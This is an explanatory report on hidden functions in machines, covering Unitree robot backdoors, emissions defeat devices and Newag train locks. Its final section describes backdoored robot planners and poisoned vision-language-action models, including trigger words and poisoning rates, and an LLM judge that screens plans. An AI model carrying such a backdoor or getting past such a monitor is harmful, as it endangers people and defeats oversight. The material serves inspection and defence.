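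Two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found that the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, came with software called CloudSail, which started automatically and opened a tunnel, a private connection that can get through a firewall. The documentation didn't mention the tunnel, and owners got no chance to accept or refuse it. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from a group of hackers in Austin, Texas, calls it an undocumented backdoor. Unitree, or anyone else with the right key, could take complete control of the robot and use it to reach other devices on its owner's network.

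The researchers obtained a key and found that 1,919 devices had connected to the service, though only two were still active, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. Most connections came from Chinese internet addresses, according to CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1*. The count includes every dog that had registered and doesn't show that anybody spied through one.

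According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for an outside company's tunnel service, that it had shut the service down, and that its newer models were unaffected. It added that many robots on the market have such a feature. Unitree's account may explain how outsiders got in, but not why the company hadn't told its customers about the tunnel.

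Makris told Axios that he couldn't say whether Unitree meant to create a surveillance backdoor or it was just "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". SecurityWeek reports that the dog also contained remains of an older tunnel program, and that the researchers wondered whether Unitree had planned a remote-control service and never finished it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the backdoor intentional, but nothing in Axios' report establishes that.

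Axios also describes the vulnerability as critical, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity agency, rates it 6.6 out of 10, or medium. AHA!'s own score of 6.1 assumes that an attacker needs high privileges. An owner worried about the maker can take little comfort from that assumption, because the maker already had the key.

The researchers told Unitree of their suspicion in December 2023 and reported the tunnel in March 2025. Unitree cancelled the known key two days later. AHA! still advises owners to disable the software on the dog itself, because the tunnel would work again if Unitree issued another key. Comparing the installed programs with a complete component list would have revealed the tunnel, as would asking why a robot dog needed that program, but a signature on the firmware would not have.

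#### Ways in that nobody declared

Outsiders can also get into a robot through mistakes in its software. In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners of Unitree robots use to set up Wi-Fi. NVD (2025) lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected, because they share firmware. Someone within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot and use it to attack others nearby. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Makris warned that an attacker could also stop the robot from accepting new firmware. It might then never install a fix.

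The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. IEEE Spectrum also mentions undisclosed data transmission from Unitree robots. An inspector can look for this by recording network traffic.

The German hacker association CCC listed a talk for its 2025 congress about a different flaw that let researchers take over any G1 connected to the internet. The flaw was in Unitree's cloud management, on a server that a hospital's inspector would never see.

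In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take control of the G1 EDU, the version for research and education. One worked over the local network and the other began over Bluetooth, and both gave him control of the computer that runs the motors, camera and speaker. *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, reports that he reproduced the flaws on four robots with firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. Laflamme pointed out that an intruder could disable collision detection or replace the trained models, either of which would be hostile programming.

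Part of the Bluetooth attack relied on Unitree's cloud service, which gave account holders a robot's key without checking that they owned the robot. Unitree fixed this in July, before Laflamme published. The fix stopped the attack as he had demonstrated it, but anyone who already had a robot's key could still use that key. He had shown the attack spreading from one G1 to another, but only with two robots in one room, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

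Unitree responded much better than in 2025. It paid Laflamme a bounty, and he called its cooperation close to ideal (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). But owners could not easily find out whether their own robots were safe, because when Laflamme published, no accessible guidance from Unitree confirmed which firmware version contained the remaining fixes. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) later reported that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked this. A hospital with a G1 should install that version or a newer one and still keep the robot on a separate network.

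Unitree gets more attention than most makers partly because researchers can afford its robots. Modern Robotics describes a similar flaw in Shark's robot vacuums, which let someone use one vacuum's digital certificate to command others in the same region. SharkNinja fixed it on its servers, so owners didn't have to install anything. The article also covers a new public database of flaws in robots and related software, in which only 127 of the 255 records on robots had confirmed evidence of a fix. Some of the other flaws may have fixes that nobody recorded, but buyers can't assume so.

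### Who should hold the keys

A robot with strict secure start-up accepts only software signed by its maker, so it also keeps out an owner who wants to remove something like the Go1's tunnel. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum.

The engineer Thomas Flayols has begun to do this with Unitree's motors. Hackaday's *Unitree GO-M8018-6 Motor Reverse Engineering* (2026) describes how he decrypted a motor controller's firmware and developed a first replacement, which he hopes to turn into an open-source version. His work could help owners who distrust the original firmware. It also means that someone with physical access to the robot might install harmful firmware in a motor, where most start-up checks don't reach.

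A reasonable compromise is to let the owner add a second public key, but only by operating a switch inside the locked case. The hospital could then approve its own software, and attestation would show which version was running. Most desktop computers already let their owners add keys. This is harder to justify for cars, because an owner who installs bad brake firmware endangers other people on the road. An independent authority should probably have to approve such a change.

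### What the law requires

Three laws cover most of this ground for machines sold in Europe.

| Law | Machines it covers | Main duties on software | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Road vehicles with updatable software, in countries that apply it | Protect updates from tampering, and record software versions with data for checking their integrity | In force since January 2021. In the EU, it applied to new types of car from July 2022 and all new cars from July 2024 |
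| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most products with software, but not cars or medical devices | List components, prevent unauthorised changes and supply security updates | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery, including most robots, but not ordinary road vehicles | Protect safety software from corruption, show which version is installed and keep evidence of changes | From 20 January 2027 |

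Regulation 156 also requires a vehicle to return to its previous version, or go into a safe state, if an update fails. The maker needs a certificate for its update process and must assess whether each update affects the vehicle's approval. These requirements help protect against outsiders and careless engineers but, like those of Regulation 155, are much less useful against a maker that hides a function.

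The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty covers products already on sale. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. The design requirements, however, generally apply only to products that reach the market from December 2027. A hospital that buys a robot before then may use it for ten years, and the robot may never have to meet them.

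One of the Act's requirements is protection against changes to programs and settings that the user has not authorised. This could matter in a case like the Go1's, because it seems to cover changes by the maker through an undeclared tunnel. However, the makers of many products are allowed to assess their own compliance.

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to meeting an inspector's daily needs. It requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely, make that information easy to obtain at any time, and collect evidence when someone changes that software or its configuration. But a displayed version number is weaker evidence than a signed attestation, since altered software could display the old number.

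None of the three laws requires a maker to offer reproducible builds or let a buyer's laboratory compile the source. The hospital has to put those rights in the purchase contract, along with the right to copy the installed software from the robot. It has far more bargaining power before it pays than afterwards.

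## Examining a machine whose source code is withheld

Many buyers don't think to ask for source code until after they have paid, and some makers refuse to show it on any terms. An inspector then has to work from the machine itself. This is slower than reading source code, but the inspector examines the program that the machine runs, so nobody has to prove that the installed version matches the approved one.

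### From the memory chip to the brakes

The work usually goes in this order:

1. Obtain the firmware lawfully. The maker's update files or repair portal may supply it. Otherwise a technician copies it from the memory of a machine that the client owns.
2. Compare a working unit with a failing one, keeping the program and the stored settings apart.
3. Search for conditions. A disassembler, a tool that turns machine code back into readable instructions, shows where the program reads the clock, the position, the hour counter or a sensor whose readings would differ during an official test.
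4. Trace what each condition changes, down to the motors, brakes or radio.
5. Confirm the effect on the machine by creating the condition, measuring, and then removing it again.
6. Record the network traffic from the first time anyone switches the machine on.

Suppose a hospital owns two delivery robots. One has run for 5,200 hours and brakes badly, while the other has run for 3,000 hours and brakes well. A mechanic finds no difference in wear. The two program files have the same fingerprint, so the inspector turns to the settings, where 14 values differ. Most are serial numbers and calibration values, but one is the hour counter. He looks for instructions that read the counter and finds one that compares it with 5,000. The program sends full current to the brakes below 5,000 hours and only 60% above it.

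He then lifts the healthy robot's wheels off the floor, sets its counter to 4,999 and runs it for two hours. If the braking weakens as the counter passes 5,000 and recovers when he sets it back, wear can't be the cause.

The comparison helps only if one of the units has already misbehaved. If every robot contains the same dormant function and nothing has triggered it yet, the inspector has to search the disassembled code. This is hard because the code has lost the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose, and a control unit can contain thousands of functions. The maker may also have encrypted part of it. Unitree protects the configuration files of its G1 humanoid with two layers of encryption, and Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, fully broke only one of them.

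### Volkswagen's test profiles

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars that cheated in emissions tests. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. These were ordinary cars with human drivers, but they remain the best documented case of a maker hiding a function from inspectors. Contag, Li and colleagues explained the mechanism in their 2017 paper *How They Did It* without access to the source code. They worked from firmware and from engineering documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online.

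In an official test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published speed schedule. The American FTP-75 test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. The schedule determines how far the car should have travelled at each moment, and Volkswagen's engine control unit checked whether the distance driven matched.

When the engine started, the control unit went into test mode if the temperatures and air pressure were within certain limits. These limits were so wide (for example, −50 to 140 °C for the coolant) that almost any start would fall within them. The control unit then measured time and distance and looked up the minimum and maximum distance that each stored test profile allowed at that time. For example, if a profile allowed 4.5 to 5.5 km after ten minutes, a car that had gone 7 km by then couldn't be following that test, so the control unit ruled out the profile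 for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out every profile, it switched to road mode. A timer or a count of engine revolutions could also end test mode.

This design errs toward running clean, because a few unnecessary clean minutes on the road do the maker little harm, while running dirty during a test could expose the cheating. General Motors had used a cruder clue in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Tests at the time took place with the air conditioning off, so the engine switched to a dirtier fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. The company paid an $11 million fine.

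In its documents, Bosch calls Volkswagen's check the "customer-specific acoustic condition", a name that suggests engine noise. The check returned 1 for a test and 0 for the road, and other parts of the program used that value to choose between two sets of calibration values. In many firmware versions, the choice affected how much exhaust gas the engine took back in. Recirculating more gas cuts nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter, so recirculating less on the road would have reduced the wear. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, the filter could last only 50,000 miles in normal use, and Volkswagen needed it to last 120,000.

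The check grew from five profiles in 2007 to ten in later firmware. Some later profiles were loose, and one matched ten different official tests, so an ordinary trip could have fit it by chance. Four firmware versions, apparently released in December 2014 for the VW Passat, ruled out the loose profiles if the driver held the steering wheel more than 20° off centre for about a second. A car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered, so turning the wheel suggested an ordinary trip. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions by that December.

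An engine's exhaust cleaning has no obvious reason to depend on the steering angle. An inspector who found that link would have had good reason to keep investigating, even without recognising any of the test profiles.

### Fiat's 1,600 seconds

The diesel Fiat 500X used the same type of Bosch control unit but had no profiles. Contag and colleagues found a timer instead.

The car's catalyst stores nitrogen oxides and fills up within about five minutes. To empty it, the engine has to burn extra fuel for a few seconds. The firmware had two sets of rules for when to do this, which Bosch's documents label "homologation", meaning official approval, and "real driving". The homologation rules could trigger emptying only in the first 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine started. After that, only the real-driving rules applied, and the engine emptied the catalyst less often.

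The European test at the time lasted 1,180 seconds, so it would have ended seven minutes before the timer did. The American test would have outlasted the timer, but Fiat sold this diesel in Europe.

Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. That may be literally true, because a timer doesn't detect whether a test is under way. It makes the car run as if it were being tested on every trip, until a test would be over. A timer alone could have an innocent purpose, such as letting a cold catalyst warm up, but the word "homologation" makes this one much harder to explain that way.

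### What Bosch supplied

Bosch built the control units and developed their software. Car makers then set each unit's calibration values to suit the car model. Contag and colleagues found no sign that the car makers had written any of the code, and thought there was strong evidence that Bosch created both devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat switched them on. They couldn't be certain that the documents from tuning sites were authentic, although the parts they checked matched the firmware. Neither the documents nor the firmware shows who asked for the functions or what each company knew about their use.

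The supplier's code in a robot's bought-in motor controller may contain a function that does nothing in one product and something harmful in another, depending on a few stored numbers. An inspector who approves the controller with one customer's values therefore hasn't approved it for the next customer.

### How CurveDiff searched hundreds of files

Having understood the Volkswagen device by hand, Contag and colleagues wrote a program called CurveDiff to look for it automatically. It relied on a standard function in the control unit that takes a point on one axis of a stored curve and returns the matching point on the other. Engine software uses this function constantly, so CurveDiff looked for pairs of calls that had three things in common with the Volkswagen check:

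- Both calls used the same input, which in the cheating code was the time since the start.
- They looked up two different curves.
- The program then tested whether a third value, the distance driven, lay between the two results.

CurveDiff extracted each pair of curves and compared them with the published tests. The tests specify speed, so it first converted this into distance covered. It ignored the last 10% of each test because some profiles ended early, and a switch to road mode that late would barely have affected the measurement.

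The researchers ran the tool on 963 firmware files. It finished 924 of them, ran out of time on 20 and could not process 19. (The paper's introduction gives the total as 926.) It found a potential defeat device in 406 files, or 44% of those it finished. The analysis took under two minutes per file on average. The files came from Volkswagen's repair portal and from tuners, and included many versions for the same models, so 44% is not the share of cars that cheated.

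At least one profile was active in 333 of the 406 files. The other 73 contained the same logic, but somebody had set all the curves to values that no trip could match. Reviewing the code alone would not have revealed this difference.

CurveDiff detects only one design, which its developers already understood. It would miss Fiat's timer, and because it examines each function separately, it could miss a Volkswagen-style check whose two lookups are in different functions. It is most useful when someone has already found a hidden function and wants to know how many other machines have it.

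Felix Domke, a co-author of the paper, went on to analyze the software from dozens of engine control units. *10 years of Dieselgate*, a talk he gave with Karsten Burger in December 2025, reviews that work. More often than not, a court accepted the suspicious logic he found as a defeat device. Burger, a court expert, discussed the problem of documenting such software for judges. An inspector who might end up in court should therefore keep the original file with its fingerprint and note the location of every instruction he relies on, so that an opposing expert can repeat the work.

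### Trains that failed after servicing

For years, Impuls trains from the Polish manufacturer Newag broke down mysteriously, often after independent workshops had serviced them. One workshop, SPS, hired members of a hacker group called Dragon Sector to find out why.

Dragon Sector compared the controller memory of trains that ran with that of trains that didn't. The controllers store their program and their settings in separate kinds of memory. A stored setting kept the blocked trains from running, and they ran again once the hackers changed it. The hackers didn't change the program, because new software would have needed official certification before the trains could return to public tracks.

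The analysts had to examine the program to find out what had set the blocking value. In *Newag admits*, an article about the first court hearing in August 2024, Woźniak describes the conditions they reported.

| Condition in the software | Possible innocent purpose |
|---|---|
| The train has stood still for more than 21 days | A safety check after a long stop, though a maker would normally document it |
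| The train's GPS position lies within an area covering an independent workshop | None that is easy to think of |
| The date is from 21 to 30 November or from 21 to 31 December (one train, 31WE-015) | A service reminder, though a reminder wouldn't stop the train or expire by itself |

The third condition probably contains a mistake. An independent workshop was due to service that train in November 2021. If somebody wanted to block it permanently from 21 November 2021, but tested "day at least 21" and "month at least 11" separately, the train would start again on 1 December, stop on the 21st and recover on 1 January. Dragon Sector reports this pattern. Anyone with access to the unaltered train can check the claim by trying to start it on 21 November.

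Newag denies that it programmed any locks, and its spokesman told Woźniak that no such function exists in the source code. The company also suggested that competitors or the hackers themselves might have tampered with the software, but its lawsuit states that Dragon Sector's work did not involve installing modified software. Another intruder could in theory have done so, but would have needed access to trains at several operators around Poland. Poland's national computer emergency team found the hackers' conclusions credible.

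The display in the driver's cab, which is separate from the controllers, also apparently shows a copyright warning if a train moves after standing still for more than 21 days. Newag itself has referred to such warnings. It is hard to see why the display would contain the same 21-day limit if an outsider had added the lock to the controllers.

No court had settled the dispute by March 2026. *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła*, published by Spider's Web, reported that Newag had filed two claims against SPS and members of Dragon Sector. The Warsaw claim sought more than 6.4 million złoty over copyright and unfair competition. The Gdańsk claim sought more than 5.1 million, mainly over damage to Newag's reputation. Poland's competition authority had opened an inquiry into Newag's practices.

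### When an owner may decompile

The Warsaw case depends partly on a judgment that the EU's Court of Justice gave in October 2021. In case C-13/20, the software company Top System had sued the Belgian state for decompiling one of the company's programs to disable a faulty function. Decompiling means reconstructing something like source code from machine code, and copyright law normally reserves it for the copyright owner. The court decided that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, even by switching a function off. The purchaser needs no extra licence, but may decompile only as far as the correction requires and must respect any valid terms in the contract.

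Newag argues that the judgment doesn't protect Dragon Sector. It says the hackers changed a setting and repaired no software, so they identified no error and didn't need to decompile anything. Woźniak compares this to claiming that a mechanic who tightened one screw had no need to understand the engine. His argument is stronger, because nobody could have known which setting to change without first analysing the program.

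A hospital that wants to check a working robot for hidden code has a weaker case for decompiling its firmware under C-13/20 than one whose robot has failed, because it can't point to an error. A prospective buyer who doesn't yet own the robot has an even weaker case. EU law separately lets a lawful user observe and test a program while running it, so measuring a robot's behaviour is usually legally safer than decompiling its firmware. In the US, exemptions renewed in 2024 let owners bypass software locks to repair vehicles, and let researchers bypass them for good-faith security work.

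An inspector should get written permission from the machine's owner, and ideally from its maker, before copying anything. Legal advice costs less before publication than afterwards. Newag's claims total 11.5 million złoty, and it is suing individual researchers as well as the workshop. The lawsuits may discourage other researchers from inspecting machines, whatever the courts decide.

### What the Unitree G1 sent

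Recording network traffic is quicker. The inspector connects the robot through a computer that logs every connection. The log shows where the robot sends data, when, and how much. If the robot encrypts its traffic, the log won't show what the data contains.

Mayoral-Vilches read the Unitree G1's data inside the robot, just before it was encrypted. On 9 September 2025 he recorded ten minutes of traffic to two servers, which he places in China. Every five minutes the robot sent a status report of about 4.6 kilobytes with its battery voltages, joint positions, motor temperatures, orientation and a list of running programs. He found no notice to the owner and no way to opt out.

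The report's summary goes further, listing audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted. However, in a shorter *Cybersecurity AI* paper on the same investigation, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) concede that their limited inspection could not confirm this. They found that the microphones and cameras fed data streams inside the robot, and that it had software that could send video to a cloud service, but they did not capture sound or images leaving the robot.

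The amount of data also argues against continuous video in that recording. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server:

187,378 × 8 ÷ 600 ≈ 2,500 bits per second

This is far too little for ordinary video and less than a normal voice call uses. The report gives a rate of about 1.03 million bits per second, but at that rate the robot would have sent some 77 million bytes. The two figures can't both describe the average flow, and the byte count seems more reliable. Even so, two or three status reports account for less than 14,000 of the bytes counted, so an inspector would want to know what the rest was. The robot's voice assistant also used a separate connection to another server.

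According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), Unitree replied that its robots work offline by default and connect only after the user authorises it. The company said they then send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's region. "Health status" could cover battery voltages and motor temperatures, but few owners would expect it to include the position of every joint. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from CIIRC, an institute of the Czech Technical University, says that even movement data can reveal routines and room layouts if collected for long enough. It adds that nobody has independently repeated the findings on a large scale. A year later, no independent audit was known to have resolved the disagreement, according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved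 security questions* (2026).

Ten minutes is a short recording, so a hospital could log the robot's network traffic for a week and compare a silent room with one where people are talking, or a covered camera with an uncovered one. If traffic rises when people talk, the robot may be sending speech, and staff can check whether the voice assistant was on. CIIRC recommends recording traffic at the first start, listing all active services, establishing what normal traffic looks like and then allowing connections only to approved addresses. Logging should continue after the purchase because a robot could still store recordings and send them later in small pieces.

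### A bus with its own SIM card

A hospital's firewall can't filter traffic that a machine sends over its own mobile connection. Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, faced this problem when it tested two electric buses in 2025. It used an isolated site inside a mountain to block outside signals. One bus was a new model from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands.

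Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that neither the VDL bus nor the Yutong bus had its cameras connected to the internet. The VDL could not receive software remotely. Yutong could reach its bus through a Romanian SIM card for updates and diagnostics, and could also reach the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or put it out of action. Ruter does not report sending such a command, or that Yutong had ever sent one.

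Some newspapers reported a theoretical risk as a proven one. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses* (2025) cites a German outlet's claim that the test had shown that 850 Norwegian buses could be controlled and stopped from China. Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that the bus's communication unit had no physical connection to steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said that updates needed the operator's approval and affected only comfort, displays and diagnostics.

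Yutong's first statement could be compatible with Ruter's finding, since a bus without power stops even if nobody can command its motor. Its claim about updates fits less well with access to the battery system. Ruter could settle the matter by trying to cut an isolated bus's power through the update channel, ideally with Yutong's help.

Ruter could protect its passengers without settling that question. According to Bus-News, the bus had only one route between the outside world and its critical systems, and removing the SIM card closes that route. Ruter also began delaying incoming signals so that it could examine updates before they reached the bus. This will be harder with later buses, whose systems are more closely connected.

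### Inspecting the machine or excluding the supplier

Some governments would rather not depend on such tests. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department adopted a rule against passenger cars whose automated-driving or connection software comes from companies linked to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on connection hardware starts with model year 2030. The rule excludes heavy vehicles, so it wouldn't have covered a bus like Ruter's.

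On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment in the US, also added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of security risks. The listing applies regardless of which foreign country they come from (FCC, 2026). According to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the definition covers mobile robots heavier than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) with sensors, a network connection and software that controls functions such as navigation. This includes many robot vacuums, but not cars, drones, regulated medical devices or fixed industrial arms.

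*FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices* (Allen, Egan and colleagues, 2026) states that new models can't get the authorisation they need for sale unless the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security grants an exception. Quartz (2026) reports that models already authorised can stay on the market and that sales to the federal government are exempt.

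The main argument for rules of this kind is that a maker can install new software the day after an inspector examines the machine. A government can also order a company under its jurisdiction to misuse access that was harmless when the inspector recorded it. On Ruter's bus, the ordinary update channel would be enough for this, without any hidden code. Inspection is also slow. Volkswagen's device went undiscovered for years, and no country has enough specialists to examine every model of every robot closely. An import rule doesn't depend on inspectors finding anything, and it keeps a country from relying on thousands of machines that a hostile government might switch off in a crisis.

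Inspection can find hidden functions in machines that a ban based on the maker's country would allow. Volkswagen is German, and Newag is a Polish company whose blocked trains ran in Poland. A ban on Chinese and Russian suppliers would have allowed both companies' machines, and a ban on all foreign goods would still have let Newag sell to Polish railways. A domestic maker has the same opportunity to hide a function as a foreign one, and often the same financial reasons. Origin rules also do not address robots already in use. Inspection can lead to a specific remedy, such as adding a firewall or removing a SIM card, that lets the owner keep the machine.

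These cases aren't a fair sample, because hidden functions are found only where someone looks. The diesel and train functions also had to run regularly to earn or save money, which gave investigators something to notice. A function meant for a war could stay dormant for years. So the absence of a proven case from a Chinese robot maker is weak evidence that none exists, and no evidence that domestically made robots are free of hostile programming.

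The FCC's own grounds are mixed. National Law Review reports that the supporting document cites a remote actor who got into thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. That sounds like an intruder using a security flaw, which can occur in robots from any country. Limiting remote access for all makers would address this risk more directly. But a flaw that the maker refuses to fix is a bigger problem when local courts can't reach the maker.

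An individual buyer, such as a hospital, should decide mainly on who controls the robot's connection. If the hospital can disconnect the robot from the network, examine each update before installing it and still use the robot, inspection provides most of the protection it needs, and the maker's nationality matters much less. If the robot stops working without a constant link to the maker's server, inspection can't cover what that server will send next year. The hospital then has to trust the company and any government that can give it orders, and it could reasonably refuse the purchase for that reason alone.

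## Screening trained models for concealed behaviour

A disassembler can reveal the instruction in a robot's firmware that reads the clock or the hour counter, but a trained model has no such instruction to find. OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, stores what it has learned in about seven billion weights. Reading them individually would reveal very little, because each movement depends on a vast number of weights and each weight affects many movements.

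### How a model can behave well until a trigger appears

An invented model with only two weights is small enough to follow. It calculates a stop score

S = 2p − 3b

where p is 1 if the camera shows a person and b is 1 if it shows a certain badge pattern. Otherwise they are 0. The robot stops when S is above 1. A person without the badge gives S = 2, so the robot stops. A person with the badge gives S = −1, and the robot drives on. In every test without the badge, b is 0 and the second weight has no effect, whatever its value.

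The −3 is easy to spot here because it is labelled in the formula. A real model's weights have no such labels, and its response to the badge would depend on many weights that it also uses for its ordinary tasks.

### A planner with a trigger word

Some robots use a language model to turn a request into a list of steps. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University planted a backdoor in these planning models. In the design they studied, a general language model runs on a central server, and each robot adds a small set of tuned numbers that adapts the model to its work, for example in a kitchen. The backdoor is in those numbers. The attacker has to supply the training data or do the tuning, but needs no access to the robot or the server. A robot maker that buys its tuning from an outside specialist therefore takes this risk.

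The researchers demonstrated the attack on a wheeled robot with an arm, using a toy knife and a toy hand. They asked it to serve an apple and added the trigger word. The first five steps of the plan suited the job: find the apple, pick it up, put it on the cutting board, find the knife and grab it. The sixth was to cut the hand. The paper doesn't give the number of trials.

Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* and Popular Science both give the trigger as "CF", but the paper gives it as the invented word "herical". An inspector doesn't need to know which is right, because the researchers put up to 20 triggers in one model, so blocking a single word would achieve little.

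The researchers tested seven language models with two triggers each. With a trigger present, the planners produced between 97.3% and 100% of the harmful steps. Without one, at least 99.4% of the output was free of them. They also ran ordinary plans from five of the models in a simulated home. All five did slightly better on average with the backdoor than without it, so a buyer who compared averages would have noticed nothing wrong. Results on single tasks changed a lot in both directions. One model's success rate at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success rate at watching TV rose from 4.7% to 50.8%.

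They also counted how often a word that wasn't a trigger set off the harmful plan by accident, which could help an inspector. For models with 10 or 20 triggers, the rate was as high as 71.6% in cruder versions of the attack and 1.6% to 2.5% in the best ones. If an inspector adds a different odd word to each of 200 commands, and each has an independent 2.5% chance of setting off the backdoor, the probability of seeing at least one harmful plan is 1 − 0.975²⁰⁰, or more than 99%. At 1.6%, it is still 96%. The test takes an afternoon and needs no access to the weights, but the word has to go where the trigger would go, and a model with only one or two triggers may have a lower rate of accidental activation.

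### A checker that remembers earlier steps

The same group also built a defence, and presented both papers at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, have a second language model judge the plan before the robot carries it out:

1. The program deletes everything from the description of the room that the plan doesn't involve.
2. The judge receives the next action, the state of the room and the actions so far, and decides whether the action is malicious.
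3. If it isn't, the language model updates the description, for example to record that the medicine is now in the cardboard box.
4. If it is, the robot stops.

The record of earlier steps matters because putting a cardboard box in the bin is harmless unless somebody's medicine is inside.

To test the checker, the researchers inserted harmful behaviours from their own list of 91 into 750 ordinary household plans. In the hardest cases, five or more harmless actions separated the harmful ones. They compared the step-by-step method with showing the judge the whole plan at once.

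| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, step by step | False share of alarms, whole plan | False share of alarms, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 9.8% | 19.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 3.7% | 24.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 7.1% | 31.1% |

For these three models, judging each step separately caught almost no additional harmful plans and raised many more false alarms. For example, the models flagged throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous. Of the other three, Llama 3.3 missed 21% of the harmful plans when shown each plan whole, and Mixtral and Phi-4 each missed nearly half. All three improved substantially when judging each step separately. A builder should therefore try both methods with the model it intends to use, especially as all six tested here are now old.

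The false alarms would be more of a nuisance in a hospital, where almost every plan is harmless, than in the test. If a judge wrongly stopped 5% of harmless plans, a robot making 50 deliveries a day would stop two or three times. Staff would probably soon learn to override the judge.

The judge also has to be trustworthy. If it comes from the same supplier as the planner, both may have the same backdoor. And the method needs a written plan, which a vision-language-action model may never produce.

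### Backdoors in models that move the arm directly

A vision-language-action model learns from demonstrations, recordings of an arm carrying out a spoken or written instruction. A poisoned demonstration pairs a trigger with the wrong movement, which can plant a backdoor in the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, tested whether a backdoor could make the arm carry out a complete task of the attacker's choice. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, tested the same thing with fewer poisoned demonstrations. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, studied whether a backdoor survives when a customer trains the model further on clean data.

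| Study | Poison used | Success in simulation | Success on a real arm | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4% of demonstrations | 58.4% | 50% | The arm does the attacker's task |
| Huang and colleagues | 1% of demonstrations | 78.2% | 57.5% | The arm does the attacker's task |
| Zhou and colleagues, after clean retraining | The attacker controls the base model | 85.9% to 95.3%, depending on the model | 79.8% | The arm fails at its own task |

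On the real arm, Huang and colleagues used two poisoned demonstrations alongside 200 clean ones for each task. When the trigger, a blue cup, was in view, the arm put the cup on a plate in 46 of 80 trials, regardless of the instruction. Without the cup, it did its proper task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for a clean model, a difference too small for any ordinary acceptance test to detect.

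These researchers also controlled how the model learned from the demonstrations, so someone who could only slip two bad recordings into another company's training data would probably achieve much less. At the same 1%, the better of two older methods averaged only 15.5% in simulation.

Zhou and colleagues calculated the 79.8% success rate for the attack from a drop in their real arm's performance. The arm was poor at its tasks even without the trigger, succeeding in about 28% of trials, and it succeeded in about 5% with the trigger. Their result still matters to anyone who downloads a base model and assumes that local training will remove any hidden behaviour.

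All of these backdoors are still laboratory examples.

### Methods for screening a model

| Method | Access it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking where data and weights came from | The maker's records and recordings | Hours of viewing for a small data set, years for a large one |
| Searching for a trigger | The weights and some clean images | Minutes for a model that recognises objects, far more for one that moves an arm |
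| Watching internal activations | The weights and recordings of normal runs | Extra computing while the robot works |
| Comparing separately trained models | Models with no common source | Training and running each of them |
| Retraining or pruning | The weights and clean data | Some loss of skill |

A buyer who can reach the model only through the maker's server can use none of these without the maker's help.

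#### Records of data and weights

The builder's component list should already identify the finished weights. It should also name the base model, every data set and whoever made each demonstration, so that an inspector knows whom to ask.

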